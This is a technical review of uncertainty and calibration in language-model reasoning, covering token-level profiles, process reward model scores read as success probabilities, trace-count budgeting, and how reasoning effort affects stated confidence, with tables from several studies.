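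The distilled DeepSeek model is the only one in the study trained for long reasoning, and it had one of the highest correlations on GSM8K but the lowest on MATH. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute low values on MATH to problems that exceed a model's ability. Another plausible cause is their 600-token limit on generation, which is far less than such models often write for a competition problem. They counted outputs without a readable answer as a separate "null" answer, so if nearly all rollouts from an early prefix run out of tokens, they count as the same answer and entropy is close to zero. As rollouts from later prefixes begin to finish, the correct answer gains probability while entropy rises, which produces a negative correlation. The correlation of −0.775 is therefore weak evidence about what happens in complete reasoning traces.

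### Uncertainty profiles

In May 2026, Grünefeld and colleagues returned to token-level measurements but kept more information about how they vary along the trace. They measured three quantities at each token. The first two are token entropy and p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. The value of p(1 − p) is highest when p = 0.5. The third quantity is how strongly p would respond to small changes in the model's parameters, which gives a rough indication of how well the training data support the choice.

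They calculated each quantity both for the next token and for the model's eventual answer, which gives six series per trace. They summarized each series with five numbers: its averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter, the slope of a fitted straight line, and how well that line fits. The resulting 30 numbers make up the trace's uncertainty profile. They trained a logistic regression on the profiles of some traces to predict whether the final answer was correct, and tested it on others.

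The experiment tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, using one trace per question. The table shows AUROC for the two models trained to write long traces and for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had the best result on GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
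| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profile has an advantage over self-certainty because it learns from labelled examples of the same test, while self-certainty needs no training. Even so, the profile did no better than self-certainty for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K. Most of the profile's information came from the next-token series. For the distilled DeepSeek model on GSM8K, these series alone reached an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.642 for the answer series. This fits the earlier evidence that answer probabilities become less useful after reasoning. A single series was often nearly as good as all six. For example, token entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.788 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.723 for Qwen3-0.6B.

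Incorrect traces generally had higher uncertainty from beginning to end, and their uncertainty usually fell less steeply. The paper's abstract and detailed results support the second finding, but its discussion associates a steeper fall with incorrect answers. The fall was closer to a straight line for correct traces in Llama-3.1-8B but for incorrect traces in the two reasoning models, so linearity was not a consistent sign of correctness.

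Grünefeld and colleagues didn't control for trace length or question difficulty. With one trace per question, the AUROC may largely reflect differences between hard and easy questions rather than between good and bad traces on the same question. Length could also affect the slope, because if two traces have the same total fall in uncertainty, the shorter one has a steeper slope per token.

Length also matters for the paper's most practical result, an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens. Such an early warning could save a lot of computation in a 20,000-token trace, but GSM8K solutions can be shorter than 300 tokens. Zhao's averaged 235 tokens with a larger Qwen2.5 model. If the 0.801 came from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the first 300 tokens may often have contained the entire solution.

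One example shows how hard it is to locate an error from a peak in uncertainty. Qwen3-0.6B had to work out how much more likely one die-roll result was than another, given probabilities of 50% and 25%. The expected answer was the difference, 25%, but in one trace the model chose the ratio and answered 200%. Uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the local average at that choice. The trace also had several earlier peaks, and the largest were at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading, where the model was only changing format.

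## Can a score for each step be read as a chance of success?

Token entropy and token confidence come from the model that wrote the trace, and a peak in either doesn't show that a step is wrong. A process reward model is a second model that reads the question and the trace so far and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model and fine-tuning the network on labelled steps. With enough data, the model learns to give each step the average label of similar steps, so the meaning of the score depends on what the labels record.

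### Two kinds of label

The labels can come from people or from rollouts (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*). Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model on 800,000 human-labelled steps. Math-Shepherd (2023) automatically labelled each step with the share of its rollouts that reached the known correct answer.

A human label records whether a step is valid, while a rollout label estimates the model's chance of reaching the right answer after that step. Suppose a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 but then corrects the error and reaches the right answer in seven out of ten rollouts. A person would mark the step wrong, but its rollout label is 0.7. Now suppose the model correctly expands a polynomial on a problem where doing so rarely leads to the right answer. A person would mark that step valid, but its rollout label might be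 0.05.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured how much an error changes the chance of success. In November 2026, they took 800 failed solutions to hard mathematics problems, which Qwen3-1.7B had written without long reasoning. A larger model judged which step in each solution was the first wrong one. Qwen3-1.7B then tried to finish the problem from just before that step and from just after it, four times each. It succeeded in 13.3% of attempts from before the step and 6.9% from after it. When the step was chosen at random instead, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%.

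The steps that the judge flagged therefore lowered the chance of success but did not always prevent it. The judge found no error in the prefixes before them, yet those prefixes still led to failure about 87% of the time. Success rates were low partly because the model had solved each of these problems in at most three of eight tries. Some flagged steps may also have been valid, which would raise the success rate after them.

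Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested the judge on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The judge has 26 billion parameters and answers a multiple-choice question with a probability for each option, without writing any text. They averaged the probabilities over both orders of the options, since order can affect them, and then rescaled the result with two parameters fitted to labelled examples.

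The table compares the judge with a dedicated process reward model and with the next-token probabilities of the language model the judge was built from. Each method was calibrated on 100 labelled solutions. F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one.

| Method | F1, first error | AUROC, steps | Brier score, steps | ECE, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
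| Judge | 0.772 | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.722 | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |

The judge is almost four times as large as the process reward model, but size can't fully explain its lead, because the next-token probabilities came from a model as large as the judge and did worst. All three methods were well calibrated in the end, so a hundred labelled solutions can be enough to turn a step score into a good estimate of whether the step is valid. The chance that a step is valid is different from the chance that the trace will succeed.

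### Product, minimum or last step

To score a whole trace, one can multiply the step scores, take the lowest, or take the last. If each of twenty steps scores 0.98, the product is about 0.67, while the lowest and last scores are both 0.98.

If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier steps are valid, then the product of the scores is the probability that the whole trace is free of errors. The minimum score is only an upper limit on that probability. For example, if each of twenty steps has a score of 0.98, the minimum is also 0.98, but the chance of at least one error is about a third.

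If each score is a continuation value, the scores should not be multiplied. Each one already accounts for everything that could still go wrong, so the chance of success after the twentieth step is the last score, 0.98. The product counts the same risks repeatedly and shrinks as the trace gets longer. With 200 steps at 0.98 each, it would be 0.018. The minimum is also unsuitable, because it ignores any later recovery. If the continuation value falls to 0.3 after a mistake and returns to 0.9 after a correction, the minimum is still 0.3.

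Corrections also make validity scores harder to read as a chance of success. A reasoning model may try an approach, find the mistake and start again. The abandoned step lowers both the product and the minimum of the step scores, even if the final solution is correct. The probability of an error-free trace can therefore be much lower than the probability of a correct answer.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge can also estimate how far a solution got before it went wrong. If q(k) is the probability that step k of n contains the first error, and q(none) the probability that no step does, they define progress as

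progress = q(none) + Σₖ q(k) · (k − 1)/n

If the scores in the twenty-step example are read as validity, progress is 0.81. This is the expected share of steps before the first error, which is useful for comparing failed attempts but isn't a probability of success.

A true continuation value also stays the same on average over the steps the model might write next, and a step score should too. For example, a value of 0.6 might rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.4 with equal probability, which averages to 0.6. If a scorer's scores rise along most traces, including those that end in wrong answers, they aren't continuation values.

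### How much the scores overestimate success

In *Know What You Don't Know* (June 2025), Park, Greenewald and colleagues compared step scores directly with continuation values, which they call success probabilities. They sampled eight traces per question from each of six models, then eight rollouts from every prefix of every trace. Each prefix's share of correct rollouts was the target for its score. Their main scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model that did well on ProcessBench.

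The scores were usually too high, especially on difficult problems. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the Brier score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems was 0.414, and overestimates accounted for 97% of it. Using only eight rollouts adds noise to the target, but this noise contributes at most about 0.03 to the Brier score.

Park and colleagues corrected the scores with quantile regression. Instead of one number, the modified scorer predicts three quantiles of the continuation value: 10%, 50% and 90%. For a quantile β, a prediction r and a measured success rate p, the training loss is

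β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p)

At β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.2 too high adds 0.18 to the loss, while one that is 0.2 too low adds only 0.02. Training therefore lowers the prediction until about 90% of the true values lie above it, so it is a cautious estimate. The researchers fine-tuned a small part of the scorer on rollouts for 500 problems from the MATH training set. The table shows the ECE before and after fine-tuning, with the 50% quantile as the corrected score.

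| Model that writes the traces | MATH-500, before / after | AIME, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 / 0.094 | 0.236 / 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 / 0.152 | 0.284 / 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 / 0.086 | 0.355 / 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 0.131 / 0.091 | 0.476 / 0.076 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 0.110 / 0.086 | 0.508 / 0.069 |

The large improvements on AIME are less impressive than they look. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of these problems with a single trace, so a scorer that always predicted zero would have an almost perfect ECE. The results for the distilled models, which solve 8% and 14%, are more meaningful, but a scorer that always predicted a low chance of success would do fairly well there too.

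Park and colleagues also tried standard rescaling methods, such as temperature scaling, which usually failed on AIME. These methods apply the same correction to equal scores, so they can't help when 0.9 is about right for an easy problem but far too high for a hard one. Fine-tuning can tell such cases apart by using the content of the problem and the position of the step.

The training labels may explain some of the overestimation. Park and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on a combination of human and automated labels, filtered for consensus. A scorer trained this way may partly measure whether a step is valid, and a valid opening step on an AIME problem is not evidence that a small model will solve it.

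### Choosing how many traces to run

An inflated score does little harm when the only task is to rank traces. It does more harm when a system uses the score to decide how much to compute. If each trace succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of getting at least one correct answer is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For C = 0.99, a question with p = 0.5 needs seven traces and one with p = 0.1 needs 44. Suppose the scorer reports 0.9 when the true value is 0.3. The formula then asks for two traces, which have only a 51% chance of including a correct answer.

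Park and colleagues applied this rule with a limit of 64 traces. They scored each question before the model had written anything, took the cautious 10% quantile as p, and used the original process reward model to choose the best finished trace. The table shows accuracy in percent, and its last column shows the average share of the 64 traces that the calibrated version used.

| Model and test | One trace | All 64 | Adaptive, original score | Adaptive, calibrated | Traces used |
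|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME | 8.9 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 18.9 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B, AIME | 14.1 | 26.7 | 14.3 | 18.0 | 96% |

With the original scores, the rule used an average of 1.04 traces per MATH-500 question for every model. One trace is enough for a 99% target only if the score is at least 0.99, so the scorer must have rated nearly every question as almost certain to be solved. It gave the same ratings whether the model solved 23% of the questions or 80%.

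With calibrated scores, the rule saved about two-thirds of the traces for the distilled Qwen model on MATH-500 and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On AIME it saved almost no traces, because it uses all 64 when the predicted success rate is below about 7%. The accuracy differences on AIME are probably mostly noise, because the test has 60 problems and the rule did much better than the full 64 traces for one model and much worse for the other.

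Accuracy stays well below the 99% target even on MATH-500. The formula gives only the chance that at least one sampled trace is correct, and the scorer still has to select a correct one. For some questions, 64 traces are also too few.

### Keeping the whole distribution

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, May 2026) extended this approach. A quantile regression predicts only the quantiles chosen in training, and its predictions can be inconsistent, with a higher value for the 40% quantile than for the 50% quantile. The paper's method learns the entire quantile curve, which by design never falls. It uses optimal transport, a way of mapping one probability distribution onto another. For a single variable, the best such map is the quantile curve itself. The method adjusts the map for each prefix using the process reward model's hidden states.

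A full distribution matters when choosing the number of traces. Suppose a question is equally likely to be easy for the model, with a success rate of 0.9, or hard, with a success rate of 0.1. The average is 0.5, for which the formula gives seven traces to reach a 99% chance of at least one success. But seven traces would almost certainly solve the question if it is easy and have only a 52% chance if it is hard, for an overall chance of 76%. Reaching 99% takes 38 traces. Ma and colleagues therefore average the chance of at least one success over the whole distribution before setting the number of traces.

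Their method had a lower average ECE than quantile regression on both tests, but the advantage was small for the reasoning models on hard problems. For the distilled Qwen model on AIME, their method reduced ECE from 0.770 to 0.423, and quantile regression reduced it to 0.433. On MATH-500, their method reduced the same model's ECE from 0.188 to 0.031, and quantile regression reduced it to 0.092. AIME is the fairer test because the MATH-500 evaluation included problems used to train the correction.

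The quantile regression in this comparison was also simplified to a single linear layer on fixed hidden states. Park and colleagues' full fine-tuning reached an ECE of 0.069 on AIME with the same scorer and the same distilled model. The two papers can't have measured ECE in quite the same way, because they report different values for the uncorrected scorer (0.508 and 0.770). Still, the results give no reason to think that the newer method is better calibrated than the original. Ma and colleagues also warn that no correction can fix a process reward model that ranks prefixes poorly.

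### Which model continues the trace

A continuation value depends on the prefix, the model that continues it, the sampling settings and the token limit. For example, a strong model may recover from a misread condition that would cause a weak one to fail.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a score's error accordingly. Let r be the score, V₁ the continuation value for the model that produced the training rollouts, and V₂ the value for the model in use. Then

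r − V₂ = (r − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂)

If r = 0.85, V₁ = 0.8 and V₂ = 0.3, the total error is 0.55. Of this, 0.05 comes from the scorer's failure to learn its training target, and the other 0.5 would remain even if it had learned that target perfectly. Qiao and colleagues tested scores on image-based problems, measuring success by having a 2-billion-parameter model continue the traces. The scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

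BayesianPRM gives the process reward model several output layers, each with its own score. A small network estimates which layers are most reliable for a given prefix. The method then shifts weight towards the lower scores by multiplying each layer's weight by exp(−r/β), where r is that layer's score, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two equally reliable layers give scores of 0.9 and 0.5. With β = 0.4, their weights change from 0.5 each to 0.27 and 0.73, and the combined score drops from 0.70 to 0.61.

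This adjustment only works when the layers' estimates differ. If a strong model produced all the training rollouts, every layer may correctly estimate that model's success rate at 90%. The combined score will then stay at 0.9, no matter how weak the model in use is. Park and colleagues address this problem more directly by collecting rollouts from the model in use.

In October 2026, Qiao and colleagues reported tests of BayesianPRM on four sets of image-based problems, with solutions generated by the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3. The average ECE was 0.186, still a large error, compared with 0.257 for a standard process reward model. When each method chose one of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 56.5% with BayesianPRM, 55.0% with the standard reward model and 54.3% with a plain majority vote.

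Another method in the comparison, BetaPRM, predicts both a success rate and how firmly the evidence supports it. Its ECE of 0.286 was worse than the standard scorer's, but it was slightly better at choosing solutions, with an accuracy of 55.7%.

### Why search favours overestimated steps

Process reward models can also guide a search while the model is writing. In beam search, the model extends each of several partial traces in several ways, the scorer rates the results, and the search continues only from the highest-rated ones. This makes errors in the scores more harmful, because a step is more likely to have the highest score if the scorer has overestimated it.

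Suppose eight candidate steps all have a continuation value of 0.5, and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the eight scores will average about 0.64. With 64 candidates, it will average about 0.73, although the chosen step's value is still 0.5. The overestimate is worse if the errors are larger for unusual steps, because a wide search finds more such steps.

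Song and colleagues describe a search on the MATH problems in which a process reward model gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct alternative. They then scored each step repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the model's network, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The wrong step's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.18, compared with 0.03 for the correct one, so the higher score was much less reliable.

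They also show how such mistakes can add up. Let ε be the chance that the candidates at a given step include an unfamiliar one, ρ the chance that the scorer then chooses wrongly, and Δ the minimum loss in the chance of success from a wrong choice. After T steps, the expected loss is at least TερΔ. With ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the expected loss over 20 steps is at least ten percentage points. If the search instead averages a growing number of dropout scores at each step, the loss grows no faster than roughly the square root of T.

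This second result assumes that the scores are correct on average, so that repeated scoring cancels the errors. But Park and colleagues found that the scores are too high on average, and repeated scoring can't remove a shared bias. The proof also adds an allowance for uncertainty to each score, but the allowance is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The theory therefore supports averaging more than it supports favouring or avoiding uncertain steps. Song and colleagues' practical method differs from the one in the proof because it rescores promising but uncertain candidates. They report that it was consistently more accurate than other search methods on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

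A different method with the same name had less success. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* trains a separate model to predict when the process reward model is unreliable, so that the search can try more alternatives at those points. The uncertainty model worked well on held-out data similar to its training data, but using it in search did no better than ordinary beam search with instruction-tuned models. With models trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, it did consistently worse as computation grew. The paper attributes these results to search reaching unfamiliar steps, where the uncertainty model fails too.

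Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that guided search beat independent sampling when the number of samples was small but fell behind as that number grew. This happened with two 7-billion-parameter models on both GSM8K and MATH.

Park and colleagues' results for the distilled Qwen model fit this pattern. Beam search with 64 candidates per step solved 82.8% of MATH-500, while choosing among 64 complete traces solved 86.4%. A version of beam search that used calibrated scores to try fewer extensions solved 87.4% with 37% of the computation. The smaller search may have done better because it had fewer chances to select a step whose score was too high, but the experiment didn't test this. For Llama-3.2-1B, however, the full beam search did better than choosing among complete traces.

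### Do the steps support the conclusion?

The steps in a trace can all be true without the conclusion following from them. For example, a model might correctly state that one film came out in 1994 and another in 1991, then conclude that the first film is older. High scores for the two factual steps don't make that answer any more likely to be right. A model can also reach the right answer by a faulty argument.

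*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks this link between the steps and the answer. It splits a response into intermediate claims and a conclusion. A 24-billion-parameter judge then assesses whether each claim is supported by the supplied text, follows from earlier claims and helps establish the conclusion. Separately, a probe estimates from the model's hidden states whether the conclusion is correct. A calibration stage then adjusts the probe's estimate using the judge's assessments and other features of the response, such as token uncertainty.

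The researchers tested ChainUQ on four question-answering datasets with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. The table compares the full calibration stage with isotonic regression, which rescales the probe's estimate without using the steps.

| Dataset | ECE, rescaling only | ECE, with step evidence | Brier, rescaling only | Brier, with step evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.157 | 0.049 |
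| MuSiQue | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| StrategyQA | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
| bAbI | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.197 | 0.148 |

The ECE was already low without the step evidence and changed little when it was added. The Brier score improved much more on three of the four sets, which suggests that the step evidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. But the same judge scores the steps and grades the final answer. If it makes an error on a question, it may mark both a faulty argument and the resulting wrong answer as correct. The evaluation would then count this as a successful prediction, so part of the improvement may come from predicting the judge's verdict.

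Long reasoning traces would need a different treatment of steps that don't support the conclusion. A model that tries two approaches and rejects one will make many claims that don't contribute to its answer. ChainUQ's criteria would count these as weaknesses, although rejecting a bad approach can be a sign of careful work. A fairer check would first identify which steps the final argument uses.

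## Does longer thinking make stated confidence more accurate?

Users can also ask a model how sure it is of its answer, even when a service hides the reasoning trace. Researchers disagree about whether longer thinking makes this stated confidence more accurate. In May 2025, Yoon and colleagues reported that reasoning models expressed their confidence better than ordinary models in 33 of 36 comparisons. In June, Mei and colleagues reported that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply.

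Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues ran the same models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Other experiments compare early and late points in one trace, or traces of natural length with traces that researchers cut short or forced to continue. A model can do well in one of these comparisons and badly in another.

### How rising accuracy can hide rising overconfidence

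Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and states 90% confidence every time, which gives an ECE of 0.30. After more thinking, it answers 70% correctly and states 95% confidence every time. Its ECE falls to 0.25, even though it is now more confident in each wrong answer. If accuracy had risen only to 61%, the same change in confidence would have raised the ECE to 0.34. The AUROC is 0.5 in all three cases because the model gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

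For a model that is overconfident in every bin,

ECE = average confidence − accuracy

A lower ECE can therefore come entirely from better answers. Checking whether the confidence itself improved requires comparing models with similar accuracy or looking at AUROC. When a paper gives only accuracy and ECE, the same formula lets readers estimate average confidence by adding the two. This estimate is too high if the model is underconfident in some bins.

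### Reasoning models against ordinary models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models from the same four families. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets: factual questions from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test. The models stated their confidence by choosing one of ten categories, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

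The factual questions are the fairest test because reasoning barely changes accuracy on them. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 71.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.129, while the distilled reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 72.7% correctly with an ECE of 0.042. The ordinary model chose one of the top two confidence categories more than 80% of the time, and the distilled one used a wider range. On NonambigQA, higher accuracy can't explain the reasoning model's better results, because GLM-Z1 was less accurate than the ordinary GLM-4 (57% against 64%) yet had a better ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

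The count of 33 out of 36 needs some correction. The results for QwQ and for Qwen3's thinking mode are identical to three decimal places on all six question sets, so at least one set of figures is almost certainly a copying error. Leaving out both models reduces the count to 21 of 24. The count also doesn't reflect that R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro was slightly worse than the ordinary model's (0.105 against 0.094). The conclusion about Qwen3 probably still holds. In a separate test in which models chose a phrase without a number, Qwen3's figures differed from QwQ's, and its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.079 with thinking and 0.169 without.

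In another experiment, Yoon and colleagues changed how ordinary models reason without retraining them, by putting three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning into the prompt. All three models improved on both factual sets. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. This is good evidence that the style of reasoning matters, though training reasoning models may have other effects too.

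In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) examined distillation and reinforcement learning separately. They compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and with Skywork-OR1-32B, which starts from the distilled model and adds reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The models stated their confidence as a percentage. Each table cell gives results for the ordinary, distilled and reinforcement-learning models, in that order. Average confidence is estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

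| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 10% / 66% / 51% | 0.752 / 0.240 / 0.183 | 85% / 90% / 70% | 0.695 / 0.813 / 0.928 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% / 63% / 64% | 0.411 / 0.217 / 0.174 | 81% / 84% / 81% | 0.603 / 0.798 / 0.790 |
| SuperGPQA | 31% / 48% / 50% | 0.446 / 0.352 / 0.298 | 76% / 83% / 80% | 0.644 / 0.659 / 0.665 |

The distilled model's ECE is lower because its accuracy is much higher, since its confidence was probably a little higher than the ordinary model's. Its confidence was more informative on two of the tests, with AUROC rising by 0.12 on AIME and 0.20 on GPQA Diamond, but AUROC hardly changed on SuperGPQA. The reinforcement-learning model was less confident than the distilled one on all three tests.

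### The same two models, with opposite results on facts

Zeng and colleagues found that the distilled model was worse calibrated than the ordinary one on factual questions. This is the reverse of Yoon and colleagues' result for the same two models. The table lists the ordinary model first. SimpleQA consists of short, difficult factual questions, and FreshQA includes questions with false premises.

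| Test and form of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, category (Yoon) | 72% / 73% | 0.129 / 0.042 | 0.769 / 0.782 |
| TriviaQA, number (Yoon) | 72% / 72% | 0.195 / 0.184 | 0.735 / 0.806 |
| NonambigQA, category (Yoon) | 52% / 49% | 0.297 / 0.195 | 0.720 / 0.749 |
| NonambigQA, number (Yoon) | 52% / 48% | 0.374 / 0.380 | 0.672 / 0.770 |
| FreshQA, percentage (Zeng) | 35% / 36% | 0.438 / 0.483 | 0.732 / 0.769 |
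| SimpleQA, percentage (Zeng) | 5% / 7% | 0.623 / 0.702 | 0.615 / 0.611 |

Much of the disagreement may come from how the models expressed their confidence. When the distilled model wrote a number instead of choosing a category, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, a larger change than the original difference between the two models. The top category counts as 95%, so a category can't express complete certainty, but this limit explains at most 0.05 of the change. When models wrote numbers, the reasoning models in all four families still had better AUROC than their ordinary counterparts on both factual sets, but three of the four had slightly or clearly worse ECE on NonambigQA.

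Question difficulty probably matters too. A model that rarely states confidence below 55% will look far more overconfident on SimpleQA, where it answers about 7% of questions correctly, than on TriviaQA.

Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, the ordinary model also left 2,492 questions unattempted, compared with 76 for the distilled model, and Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on attempted questions. When they compared only the questions that both models attempted, accuracy was almost equal (17.4% and 17.5%), but the distilled model's ECE was still higher (0.640 against 0.591). It was therefore about five percentage points more confident but no more accurate. It also attempted nearly every question, which is a further sign of overconfidence that ECE doesn't measure.

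Larger models did better. On shared factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.317, compared with 0.496 for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. R1's accuracy was seven points higher and its average confidence was about eleven points lower, and both differences contributed to the lower error.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026), a preregistered study, also found that reasoning models were better calibrated. It introduced a test called LifeEval that avoids most of the problems with accuracy. Given a person's sex and age, a model predicts the age at which the person will die and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables provide the true probability. Five reasoning models and six chat models made almost equally good predictions (average scores of 54.2% and 52.8%,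 where the best possible was 56.8%). Average confidence was 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models, with ECEs of 0.037 and 0.150 respectively.

Overconfidence rose by about seven percentage points for every ten-point fall in the best achievable score in the chat models, but by less than two in the reasoning models. However, the groups aren't matched pairs. The chat group includes old or small models, such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama-3.1-8B, and all the models received a prompt to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are a closer comparison, and the reasoning model is also better calibrated there, with an ECE of 0.031 for R1 and 0.124 for V3.

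### Early against late in one trace

Yoon and colleagues tracked confidence through each reasoning trace by cutting it at every tenth of its length and making the model give an answer and its confidence at that point. They used TriviaQA and NonambigQA, where accuracy changes little over the course of a trace. In the reasoning models, calibration and discrimination generally improved steadily, although the trend in ECE was not significant for Qwen3. The non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement, and some were worse calibrated by the end.

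Removing the whole reasoning trace from R1-Distill-Qwen raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.150 and lowered its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.689. Yoon and colleagues had forced the model to assess its confidence at the end of the trace, since it rarely did so unprompted. With only that passage removed, the ECE was 0.063, so most of the trace's benefit to ECE came from thinking about the question.

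This is compatible with Welch and colleagues' finding that answer-token probabilities were worse at ranking answers after reasoning, because stated confidence can reflect the alternatives that came up during the reasoning.

*CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before thinking concerns whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards concerns whether a particular answer is right. Brier score and AUROC can therefore improve somewhat after thinking simply because there is now an answer to inspect. Not having an answer yet doesn't inherently worsen ECE, because confidence can be well calibrated without anticipating which answer a run will produce.

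In October 2026, Kale's *Beyond Calibration* tested two recent models' confidence before and after they solved a problem. Before attempting each question, the model estimated its chance of success. It then solved the question step by step and, in a separate request, was shown its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The test covered 750 TriviaQA questions, 500 mathematical questions from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles.

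| Model and task | ECE, before / after | AUROC, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, TriviaQA | 0.195 / 0.194 | 0.567 / 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 / 0.315 | 0.719 / 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 / 0.286 | 0.679 / 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, TriviaQA | 0.071 / 0.077 | 0.656 / 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 / 0.108 | 0.500 / 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 / 0.472 | 0.767 / 0.695 |

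AUROC rose in five of the six cases, most clearly for Claude on mathematics, where the gain was large. Most of the rises were small compared with their uncertainty. Both estimates concern the same answers, so accuracy can't account for any change in ECE. On the logic puzzles, seeing a finished solution evidently lowered GPT-5.4's average confidence, probably by about 20 percentage points, and raised Claude's, probably by about 13.

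These results compare confidence with and without an answer. Kale didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so they don't show how confidence changes with trace length.

### Low against high effort

Mei and colleagues varied reasoning effort for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini and averaged the results. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut ECE by 5.5%. If these are percentage points, average confidence must have risen by about five points. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already high, little changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

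These results resemble the example of a model whose confidence rises from 90% to 95%. A general rise in confidence of about five points would reduce ECE on GPQA, where accuracy rose by more, and increase it on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose by less. Thinking could therefore have had the same effect on confidence in both benchmarks.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero by selection, so a model's ECE equals its average confidence. ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, which means that the models became that much more confident in answers that stayed wrong. This harms users who rely on the stated number. But it doesn't show that confidence became less useful for finding errors, because confidence in correct answers may have risen by as much or more. The paper reports calibration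 errors and not AUROC, so its results don't show whether this happened. In Del and colleagues' experiments with gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence remained a strong signal at high effort.

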